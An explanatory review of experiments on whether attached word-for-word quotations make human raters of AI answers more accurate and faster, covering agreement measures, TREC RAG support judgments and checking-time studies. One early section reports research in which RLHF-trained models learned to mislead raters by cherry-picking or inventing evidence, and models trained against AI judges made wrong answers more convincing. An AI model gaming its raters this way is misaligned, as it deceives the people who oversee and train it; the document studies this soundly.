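# Do attached quotations make human raters more accurate and faster? The experimental evidence

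## What raters do, what a quotation adds, and how the effect is measured

A rater is a person paid or asked to judge whether an AI system's answer is correct, supported by its sources, or good. Many rating interfaces show an attached quotation beside each claim in the answer. The quotation is copied word for word from the source that should support the claim. Designers expect it to make ratings more accurate and faster because the rater can read a few sentences instead of searching the web. Experiments have tested parts of that expectation, and the results depend heavily on whether the AI's answer was correct.

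### Why human ratings matter

Developers use ratings both to train models and to evaluate them. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer fits a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In evaluation, the ratings themselves are the result, reported for example as the share of answers that raters accept. Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. AI systems now do a growing share of the rating. But developers still use human input to train the AI raters and human judgments to check them, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

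Rating errors therefore feed back into the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, two seven-billion-parameter models far weaker than current systems. In the question-answering task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The model was then trained with RLHF against a reward model fitted to human judgments of the same kind of task. Readers accepted wrong answers 41.0% of the time before this training and 65.1% after it, while the model's answers were hardly more often correct. On a programming task, the same rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. Word-for-word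 quotations rule out invented evidence, but a model can still cherry-pick which passages to quote.

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model trained against an AI judge instead of a human rater can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate if the judge has no reference answer.

### Where the expectation came from

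*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the two systems that set the pattern, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and copied extracts from the pages it visited. Raters compared two answers, each shown with its extracts, and the instructions did not require them to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that judging whether a claim is true is very hard, because the claim can be technical, subjective or vague, and that judging how well a set of sources supports it is much easier. They also thought it was easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, which should make raters agree more.

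The software for GopherCite, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, could force the quoted part of each output to match the retrieved document exactly. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) argued in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that a specific quotation requires less effort from raters than a link to a whole web page.

These are plausible premises, but neither project tested them by having raters judge the same answers with and without quotations. WebGPT comes closest. In one comparison, the researchers stripped all references from the model's answers, and raters preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But the researchers also hired new contractors for this comparison and gave them much shorter instructions, and no parallel group saw the same pairs with references, so the 69% doesn't show how references affect raters. GopherCite's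 one rating without quotations can't show this either, because the raters had a different question to answer and could see a list of trusted correct answers. WebGPT does report that raters with references agreed with one another 73% of the time and took about ten minutes per comparison, but without matching figures for raters who had no references, we can't tell whether references improved agreement or speed.

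The same paper gives the main objection to its method, which is that rewarding answers for convincing references encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, whether or not they are fair. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on it too much.

### Support judgments and truth judgments

A rater making a support judgment decides whether a given source backs a given claim, while a rater making a truth judgment decides whether the claim is correct. The two judgments usually agree but can differ.

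Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to attract common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues had raters assess the same answers to this set for both support and truthfulness. Raters found 59.3% of them supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The questions were built to provoke falsehoods, so this 37-point gap is larger than one should expect in ordinary use. Part of the cause applies more widely, though, because hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, and a model that must quote something therefore has nothing to quote for the true answer. Unreliable sources can also cause this gap. *Correctness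 is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes that an answer can be wrong even when it accurately cites its source, because the source itself may contain false information.

Studies differ in how far they ask raters to judge support or truth, which matters when comparing their numbers. The scoring instructions in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), written for AI judges, define a pure support judgment. The score is 1 if the cited page supports the facts and 0 if it contradicts them, omits them or leaves them unverifiable. GopherCite's instructions mixed support and truth. They told raters to treat Wikipedia as always correct, but also to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. WebGPT's raters could count a claim as supported because a reliable reference backed it or because it was common knowledge. Jain and colleagues wanted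 a truth judgment and let raters research each sentence online.

A quotation gives a rater most of what they need to judge whether a source supports a claim. It is only one piece of evidence about whether the claim is true, and the system under review chose it. An improvement in judging support is therefore weak evidence of an improvement in judging truth, which is harder.

### Accuracy, time, agreement and confidence

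**Accuracy** is the share of judgments that match the gold label, the answer that the experimenters treat as correct. Gold labels vary in quality. For their reading task, Wen and colleagues used the judgments of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. For programs, they ran test cases, which leave less to opinion. Jain and colleagues used labels from especially careful human raters. Where specialists disagree, accuracy is much less meaningful, because it mostly measures agreement with one group of experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that experts judging how AI responses handled boundaries had an intraclass correlation of just 0.087, on a measure of agreement between graded scores where 1 is perfect agreement.

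**Time** is the number of seconds or minutes per judgment. One version, time to verify, measures how long a person takes to decide whether a sentence is supported by its citations. In experiments that set a deadline instead, any saving in effort can show up only as higher accuracy. Time has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because raters also get faster when they stop checking.

**Agreement** is how often raters give the same label. The raw percentage flatters raters who use one label most of the time, since they would often match by luck. Kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

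κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 200 claims. Both say "supported" on 145, both say "not supported" on 25, and they disagree on the other 30, with each rater saying "supported" on 15 of those. They agree on 170 of 200, so P_o = 0.85. Each rater said "supported" 160 times, or 80% of the time. Two people who labelled at random at that rate would both say "supported" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say "not supported" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so P_e = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which means that 85% agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

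Kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on how often raters agree. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show that the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when the two labels are about equally common, and 0.32 when one label takes up 85 to 90% of the ratings. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, a 2025 paper, describes the same effect in groups of more than two raters. So a kappa from a set of mostly well-supported claims is not directly comparable with one from a balanced set.

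Agreement between raters measures reliability, while agreement with a gold standard measures validity. A misleading quotation shown to every rater could make them agree more with each other and less with the gold standard. WebGPT reasonably hoped that references would bring raters closer together, but closer agreement would not by itself have made them more accurate.

**Confidence** is how sure raters say they are. Wen and colleagues asked raters to choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and found that RLHF led them to confidently label wrong outputs as correct. They caution against reading the figures as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing 50%. Confidence is informative mainly alongside accuracy, because a quotation could make raters more sure of their judgments, including the wrong ones, without making them more accurate.

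### Right and wrong answers counted separately

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, a_c the accuracy of raters on the right (correct) answers and a_w their accuracy on the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is the weighted average

(1 − e) · a_c + e · a_w

The false positive rate in Wen and colleagues' study is 1 − a_w, so its rise from 41.0% to 65.1% means that a_w fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

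Now take invented figures for raters who work first without quotations and then with them.

| | Right answers (a_c) | Wrong answers (a_w) | Average if e = 0.2 | Average if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without quotations | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| With quotations | 85% | 50% | 78% | 67.5% |

When one answer in five is wrong, quotations seem to raise overall accuracy by eight points, but they lower accuracy by 20 points on the wrong answers, which raters are there to catch. If half the answers were wrong, the same behaviour would lower overall accuracy. At some error rate between 20% and 50%, the gain and loss cancel. Overall accuracy reveals less about how well raters catch errors when the AI makes few of them. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a fall in accuracy on those answers (a_w) from 70% to 20% lowers overall accuracy by only 2.5 points.

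The pattern in the table could arise without raters reading any better. A rater who accepts every answer scores 100% on the right ones and zero on the wrong ones. If a quotation only makes raters more willing to accept answers, a_c rises and a_w falls, and the average may well improve. If it improved their judgment, a_c would rise without a_w falling.

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as raters doing worse than the unassisted baseline (people doing the same task without the help) on cases where the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as raters still judging wrongly on cases where the AI is right. Only the first definition includes a baseline. Almost any experiment will find some under-reliance, and its size is hard to interpret without knowing how often unassisted raters err on the same cases.

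The meaning of "the AI is wrong" also depends on the set-up. It means that the answer is wrong if the AI wrote it, but if the AI is an assistant judging someone else's claim, it means that the verdict is wrong, and the claim itself may be true. Such an assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations, so a rater may do well on "wrong" cases because the quotations were sound. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their measure.

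### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effect of quotations, an experiment should have raters judge the same items with and without them. Otherwise a difference in accuracy may only mean that one set of items was easier. The experiment should assign quotations at random, because people who choose to open a source are probably more careful already. The groups should not differ in any other way. If an explanation, a verdict or a confidence score comes with the quotation, the experiment can't separate its effect from the quotation's.

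The measured effect of a quotation can depend on what raters have without it. They may have only the claim, the full source, or a search engine, and a quotation might easily improve on the claim alone while adding nothing for a rater who has the full source. Raters may also remember questions they have already seen, so Wen and colleagues never showed a rater the same question twice. Over-reliance can be detected only on wrong answers. If 20% of 200 answers are wrong, that leaves 40 items, so failing to detect over-reliance in such a test is weak evidence that it is absent.

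Jain and colleagues came close to this standard. They split their raters into ten non-overlapping groups, gave one group no help, and collected a new unassisted baseline because skill can change with practice and performance can vary with the time of day or week. Their evidence-only assistance gave raters both search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The study also included a group that saw only search results, which is needed to separate the effect of the quotations from that of the search results.

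## Judging whether a cited passage supports a claim

A rater given an attached quotation only has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim. When trained raters have written rules and a yes/no question, two of them give the same answer about nine times in ten. They agree less often when they can also answer that a source partly supports the claim. In a large 2025 study, trained assessors made enough clear mistakes to cast doubt on using their labels as a gold standard.

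### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, formally defined when a source supports a statement. A statement is attributable to a source, whether or not the source is correct, if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

Raters have to read the statement in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the claim to test is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this claim, even though it doesn't state his age. Other inferences are less secure because they depend on background knowledge. A source that lists the running times of three films as 178,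 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows that these three films make up the trilogy, so two attentive raters could answer differently.

Rashkin and colleagues split the judgment into two steps. The rater first sees the system's output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decides whether all of the information in the output is clear. Only raters who answer yes then see the source and judge whether it fully supports everything in the output. The researchers hid the source at first because a rater who can see it may overlook unclear wording, such as a "she" that only the source explains. In the second step, raters answer no if even one detail is unsupported or the wording is misleading.

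The raters were nine full-time employees in Hyderabad, India. They had far more training than the paper's term for them, "crowd annotators", suggests. In a pilot they explained every rating, and the researchers used those explanations to find common mistakes and rewrite the instructions. Five raters then judged each example, and the majority answer counted. Many of the outputs came from versions of T5, a Google model from about 2020 that is much weaker than current systems.

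The table gives the results for the second step, the support judgment. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Two raters gave the same answer | Alpha between raters | A rater matched the experts | Alpha against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (QReCC) | 89% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 88% | 0.79 | – | – |
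| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 89% | 0.69 | 86% | 0.61 |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 92% | 0.74 | – | – |

The ratings were also plausible where the researchers knew roughly what to expect. Raters found 99.4% of the clear summaries attributable when a system had copied the sentences from the article. On one conversation task, they found 87 to 88% of clear answers attributable when a trained model had been given the source document, and only 22 to 25% when it had not. Raters were less reliable at the first step, judging whether a news summary was clear by itself. They disagreed a good deal with each other (alpha 0.46), and their agreement with experts was no better than chance.

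The experts were two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 examples from each of two tasks and discussed them until they agreed. Raters matched these experts less often than they matched each other. If the five raters made their mistakes independently, 89% agreement between pairs would mean that each of them erred on about 6% of examples, and the majority would be wrong about once in 500. Yet individual raters differed from the experts on 22% of the conversation examples and 14% of the summaries. Much of that difference must come from habits the raters shared, which a majority vote can't correct. In one example, the answer named John Mayer as the creator of a charity fund, but the source's sentence about the fund gave its founder's name only as "Mayer". The raters accepted the match and the experts, who were generally stricter, did not. The experts weren't necessarily right, but reading the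 same rule differently was enough to lower agreement.

### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

At the yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups run their systems on shared questions, and trained assessors provided by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judge the results. The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tested systems that retrieve passages and write answers that cite them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' judgments of whether the cited passages supported the answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

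The study covered 45 submissions on 36 topics, which the organisers chose from Bing search logs because they call for long answers. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the organisers had the budget to judge only the first. Passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters, longer than most attached quotations but much shorter than a web page.

Assessors and GPT-4o rated support on the same three levels. Full support means the passage backs all of the information in the sentence, partial support means it backs only some of it, and no support means the passage is irrelevant and backs none of it. On 22 topics, the assessors made 6,742 judgments from scratch. On the other 14, they made 4,165 judgments with GPT-4o's label visible, which the study calls post-editing.

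Assessors working from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. The label counts imply a kappa of about 0.33. The next table shows the judgments as percentages of all sentence-passage pairs. Four of its cells were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
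| Assessor: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

Partial support was one of the two labels in 83% of the mismatches. Some of this is unavoidable with a middle category, since random labelling at the same rates would give about 65%. In 7.4% of all pairs, one label was full support and the other was no support. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of the mismatches. Merging partial and no support into a single "not fully supported" category raises agreement to 74%.

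In the post-editing condition, agreement between the assessors and GPT-4o rose to 72%, with an implied kappa of about 0.57. This doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels made the assessors more accurate, because the two conditions covered different topics and an unsure assessor may simply keep the label on the screen. The assessors still overruled GPT-4o on the widest disagreements, marking no support where it had marked full support on 6.3% of pairs, compared with 5.9% when they labeled from scratch. The largest relative gain in agreement was on partial support, which both chose for 18.7% of pairs, compared with 11.9% from scratch. A person would have least reason to insist on a different answer in these cases.

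### Why careful raters split on partial support

One of the study's topics was how Taylor Swift's age affected her relationships. According to a sentence in one answer, Swift's understanding of relationships developed as she matured, and she became less naive and more discerning in choosing partners. The cited passage is about a single break-up in 2010, and quotes an unnamed source who describes her as inexperienced at the time and adds that "now she's way less naive". The assessor judged that the passage gave no support for the sentence, while GPT-4o judged that it gave partial support.

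The sentence makes three claims. The passage directly states the first, that she became less naive, and implies the second, that her understanding developed, by contrasting the past with the present. It doesn't mention the third, how she chose later partners. Under the written definitions, the answer is "partial" because the passage supports only some of the sentence.

A careful rater could still defend either of the other labels. A rater who thinks the main point is that she chooses better partners will find nothing about that in a passage on one break-up, and will choose "no support". One who thinks being less naive means being more discerning will treat the last claim as a restatement and choose "full support". The definitions depend on the words "all" and "some", but give no rule for dividing a sentence into claims, for how large an inference to allow, or for whether one matching phrase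 is enough to count.

Attached quotations often support only part of a claim, because a short extract can leave out something the claim needs. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. An AI judge then compared each claim with its quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the other claims were partly supported, and only two had quotations that supported no part of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims.

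One of the study's example claims is a recommendation to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. This case is easier to judge than the one about Swift because a rater can point to the single missing fact.

For most of these claims, the missing support was elsewhere in the guideline. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of the model's claims that were supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A rater who sees only the quotation and one who sees the whole section could therefore reach different verdicts on the same claim, each correct for the text they saw.

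### Re-judging the disagreements

To check who was right when an assessor and GPT-4o disagreed, Thakur and colleagues randomly drew about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and asked another person to judge them from scratch. On pairs from the from-scratch condition, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, agreed with the original assessor 31% of the time, and chose the remaining label 18% of the time. On pairs from the post-editing condition, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time.

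The independent judge also had a higher kappa with GPT-4o than with the assessors, both on the from-scratch pairs (0.29 versus −0.03) and on the post-editing pairs (0.27 versus 0.07). The sample contained only disagreements, so these values are not comparable with kappas from ordinary samples.

The result is stronger evidence against the assessors than for GPT-4o. The independent human judge marked half of the 537 pairs as fully supported, whereas GPT-4o marked about half as partially supported and the original assessors marked 47% as unsupported. A second AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more closely, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs, but it also tended to choose partial support, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. The independent human judge was also only one person, who may have been lenient.

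The individual examples are more persuasive because a reader can check them. Some assessors overlooked explicit support, often in the middle or near the end of the passage. One assessor marked no support for a sentence saying Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave those exact ages. Less often, an assessor marked full support where the passage offered none, as with a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a break-up. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on memory or general knowledge of the topic instead of the passage.

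GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused terms with similar meanings, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported because it missed information at the end of the sentence. It also rated sentences as partially supported when the passage only shared a theme with them.

A short quotation should make raters less likely to overlook something, because it gives them little text to read. It can't prevent raters who already believe a claim from accepting it without reading the quotation, though instructions may help. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) required annotators to use only the displayed passage and ignore whether the claim might be true on other grounds.

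### Human labels as a gold standard

The re-judging suggests that a single assessor's labels are an imperfect gold standard. When assessors labeled from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of pairs, and the independent judge sided with the assessor on 31% of the sampled disagreements. If the judge would also have accepted every label on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, which the study did not test, the judge and the assessor would have matched on only about 70% of pairs (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.31). In that case, a careful rater could score 70% against the official labels and still be as accurate as the assessor who made them.

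For experiments on quotations, errors in the gold labels shrink the effect that the researchers are trying to measure. Take yes/no labels of which a share g is wrong, independently of the raters' own mistakes. A rater whose true accuracy is a will score

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g = g + a(1 − 2g)

If 15% of gold labels are wrong, a real improvement from 70% to 80% appears as an improvement from 64% to 71%.

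Errors that are not independent can do more harm. If the person who made the gold label missed a sentence in the middle of a long passage, and the attached quotation is that sentence, raters who see the quotation will answer correctly but be marked wrong, while raters who also miss the sentence will be marked right. Gold labels from several people who discuss their disagreements offer better protection than one person's reading.

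Noise of this kind matters less for ranking systems, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out in an average. At TREC 2024, the rankings from assessors and from GPT-4o had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, meaning they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Using the same three levels and a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found that system rankings agreed well while scores on single topics scattered. An experiment on raters needs correct labels for individual claims, and a stable ranking of systems offers little assurance of that.

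Cost also leads organisers to mix human and AI labels. In another TREC 2025 track, GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgments needed, almost a third. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), the reliability of the labels needs further investigation.

### Agreement in newer studies

Some recent studies report much closer agreement between people than the TREC re-judging would suggest. *Verifiable by Construction* reports a kappa of 0.85 between two of its authors, who labelled 70 claims with their quotations without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. They used a four-level scale that added "contradicted" to the three levels used at TREC, and had the advantage of working on the project that defined the categories. The result shows that two people can apply the scale consistently, but it is weaker evidence about how clinicians short of time would use it.

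In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators judged 100 cited claims. They agreed on 94 when choosing between supported and not supported (kappa 0.81) and on 91 when choosing among four verdicts (kappa 0.74). But one annotator used the "partial" verdict ten times and the other used it three times. The first version of the study's AI scorer used it 40 times on the same claims. After the researchers corrected the scorer, its remaining disagreements with the annotators were all over claims that they had accepted but it did not rate as fully supported.

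The same boundary caused most of the disagreement in *SimInter* (2026), where three annotators each labelled 105 claims. In 32% of the comparisons between two annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". Merging those two labels removes these disagreements but puts nearly every claim in one category, which lowers kappa. One pair of annotators agreed on 93.3% of the merged labels but had a kappa of only 0.20. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, recommends Gwet's AC1, a different chance-corrected measure, for labels this lopsided.

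Raters disagree more when a scale has more levels, though some of the disagreement is harmless. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), two annotators rated support for 50 claims with quotations on a scale from 1 to 5. Their most common disagreement was between 1 and 2, and both scores counted as no support in the final analysis.

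Kappas in other studies range from 0.37 in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) to 0.87 and 0.92 among eTracer's trained annotators. The studies differ in their scales, mix of labels and annotators, so no single value represents the reliability of support judgments in general.

### Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

None of these studies gave the same claims to untrained crowd workers and to trained annotators, so the evidence on training is indirect. The best indirect evidence comes from Rashkin and colleagues, whose team leader audited samples of the ratings from each batch. For news summaries, 67% of the sampled ratings passed in the first batch, 87% in the second, 94% in the third and 100% after that. The first sample held only a handful of ratings, but the improvement fits what the researchers saw elsewhere. On the conversation tasks, the average time per rating fell from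 137 to 73 seconds as the raters gained experience, and at least 97% of the sampled ratings passed throughout.

The NIST assessors overlooked sentences despite their training. Unlike the raters in Hyderabad, they chose among three levels instead of answering yes or no, and they had no five-person vote to outweigh a careless answer. Either difference could matter as much as the training.

Experts in a subject seem to apply a stricter standard, but stricter judgments are not always more accurate. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers in AI and language processing to judge 80 claims from AI-written scientific reports, each shown with excerpts from its sources. A claim counted as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. The researchers agreed with an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements,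 they withheld full support where the AI judge had granted it. The NIST assessors were also stricter than GPT-4o, yet the independent judge who reviewed their work found full support more often than either. Experimenters therefore can't correct for human error by assuming it always runs in one direction.

Many of the researchers' difficulties came from the claims themselves. They often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and excluding these raised agreement from 69% to 75%. Rashkin and colleagues' first step is meant to remove such claims before anyone looks at a source.

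Hwang and colleagues also compared experts who judged questions near their field with experts who judged questions they had written about their own research. The experts' ratings and the AI judge's scores agreed on which report had better-supported claims in 63% of comparisons in the first setting and 53% in the second. The researchers suggest that specialists have firmer expectations about how much evidence a claim needs. The difference is weak evidence at most, because the two settings used different questions and had only 60 and 75 comparisons. The legal study also had a small sample. Its three analysts had only ten citations in common in each dataset, so changing one label would change the agreement between two of them by ten percentage points.

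Ordinary crowdsourcing platforms may be a poor place for this work, however good the instructions. Rashkin and colleagues point out that judging support requires close reading, and that those platforms reward speed and low cost.

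## Time needed to check quoted, paraphrased and freely worded answers

Raters check a sentence fastest when it is a quotation. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found that paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, and that sentences from one system that wrote freely took about three times as long as quoted ones. Raters also found the quoted answers less useful. The experiment showed raters the cited passage with the relevant words highlighted for every type of answer, so it didn't measure how much time an attached quotation saves.

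### One question in several wordings

Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions from four sets: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and medical questions from consumers. Seven systems answered them, five of them using the same source passages. For the quoted answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 joined word-for-word quotations, averaging 14.5 words each, with a few words of its own. It then rewrote each quoted answer in three ways, each freer than the last. The other two systems found their sources separately. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google tool called Vertex then searched for supporting passages. The other was Google's Gemini app as of August and September 2024.

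| Answer | What the wording does | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages | Lists passages of about 1,000 characters | 236 | – |
| Quoted | Joins word-for-word quotations | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations, adding and dropping nothing | 60 | 1.33 |
| Condensed ("entailed") | Drops details and draws conclusions, but adds no new claims | 33 | 1.90 |
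| Free ("abstractive") | May also add claims without support | 38 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | Free, with citations found afterwards | 34 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | Free, with at most one citation per sentence | 48 | 1.00 |

One question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations. The first is "La Vuelta de Martín Fierro is a 1974 Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi". A rater only has to check that the source means what the quotations seem to mean.

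The paraphrased answer gives much the same facts in new words, so the rater has to match each phrase to its source. For example, the paraphrase describes Dawi as "recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema", while the source only calls him an Argentine director and screenwriter, so the rater must decide whether "recognized" adds something. Neither of these responses answers the question. The condensed version does, in one sentence: no, because Dawi is Argentine and the other director, Reg Traviss, is British. The rater has to combine three citations to check it.

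To check a freely worded answer, a rater may have to look beyond the cited sentence. Asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, GPT-4 named Elaine Stritch and cited a sentence that refers to the actress only as "she". The rater has to find her name elsewhere in the same passage.

### How the researchers measured time

The raters were 31 workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid about $16 an hour. They had passed a screening task and acknowledged personal feedback on it. Before timing began, each rater read the whole answer and scored its fluency and usefulness. The timer started when the first sentence appeared beside its cited passages, and stopped when the rater had used the "according to" test to decide whether those passages together supported everything in the sentence. No rater checked citations in two differently worded answers to the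 same question, since already knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

People read at different speeds, so the researchers divided each time by the same rater's average for quoted sentences:

relative time = seconds spent on this sentence / the rater's average seconds per quoted sentence

If a rater usually needs 20 seconds for a quoted sentence and spends 30 on a paraphrased one, the relative time is 30/20, or 1.5. A slower rater who needs 40 and 60 seconds gets the same result. Quoted sentences average 1 by definition. Dividing by the time for quoted sentences also helps with practice effects, because raters tend to speed up during a study. This mattered for GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini, because 14 of the original workers rated their answers about a month after the other answers. Those workers checked quoted answers again in the second round, so that round had its own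 baseline.

On this scale, paraphrased sentences averaged over 1.4 and sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex about 3. Relative time rose as the wording became freer in all four sets of questions. The paper plots 95% confidence intervals around its averages and describes quoted sentences as significantly faster to check than every other kind.

Raters scored bare source passages lowest for usefulness, quoted answers higher, and the freer wordings highest. When a quoted answer missed the top score, its paraphrased version reached that score 65.4% of the time and its condensed version 89.6% of the time. Some of this improvement would appear even if raters had scored the same quoted answers again, because a second score is sometimes higher by chance. But the complaints about quoted answers make sense, because these answers were often long-winded, could list the premises without drawing the conclusion,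 and used words such as "bicameral" when written for third-graders.

The paper reports that perceived usefulness rose by over 200% from bare passages to GPT-4 + Vertex. This can't be a ratio of average scores, since an average on a scale from 1 to 3 can at most triple, which is a 200% increase, so the direction is more informative than the size. Raters also didn't necessarily know whether an answer was true when they judged how useful it seemed. They liked the answers from GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini, but found only 43.4% of GPT-4 + Vertex's sentences and 15.0% of Gemini's fully supported by citations.

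### What the extra time is evidence of

Freer sentences usually had more citations to read, which could explain most of the threefold difference in checking time. Cited sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex had 2.6 times as many citations as those in the quoted answers, so they would have taken about 2.6 times as long to check even if each citation had taken the same time. Citation counts are a poor explanation for the paraphrases, which had only 12% more citations per sentence but took over 40% longer. Gemini's sentences had fewer citations than the quoted ones and still took longer than the condensed ones. The paraphrases are therefore better evidence that wording itself matters, particularly as GPT-4 wrote them from the same quotations.

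Unsupported sentences took longer to check and were more common in the freer answers, which may also explain part of the increase in checking time. When Worledge and colleagues looked only at sentences that raters had judged fully supported, relative time still rose as the wording became freer.

In the quoted condition, software had matched every quotation to its source, and raters were told to trust that the wording was exact. They could therefore skip comparing the wording with the source, which they had to do for every paraphrase. Many real interfaces lack this guarantee, and without it the quotations would probably have saved less time.

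In the quoted condition, the quotation was the whole answer. An attached quotation usually accompanies a claim in the AI's own words, which is closer to the paraphrased and condensed conditions, and the rater still has to work out whether the two mean the same thing. The 40% is a fair estimate of how much time that comparison adds, but it doesn't measure what raters would lose without the quotation.

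Quoting also saves less time per whole answer than per sentence. Condensed answers were about 40% shorter than quoted ones, so raters had less to check, and checking a whole one took about as long as checking a quoted answer, or somewhat longer. Paraphrased answers were as long as quoted ones and still took longer to check. These totals include only answers with a citation on every sentence, which may have been the easiest to check.

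The experiment had no gold labels, so it measured how quickly raters reached verdicts but not how accurate they were. After each timed verdict, raters also judged whether the citations supported anything in the sentence, and the researchers reviewed some of the citations rejected at that step. They disagreed with 13 of the 16 rejections in quoted answers, 17 of 40 in condensed answers and 6 of 40 in answers from GPT-4 + Vertex. The 16 rejections came from 1,466 citations, so raters rarely rejected a quotation wrongly. But the review doesn't show how many bad citations raters accepted, the error that faster checking might be expected to cause. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether citations help people detect false content, and suggest that users may not examine slow-to-check citations thoroughly enough.

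### Shorter citations

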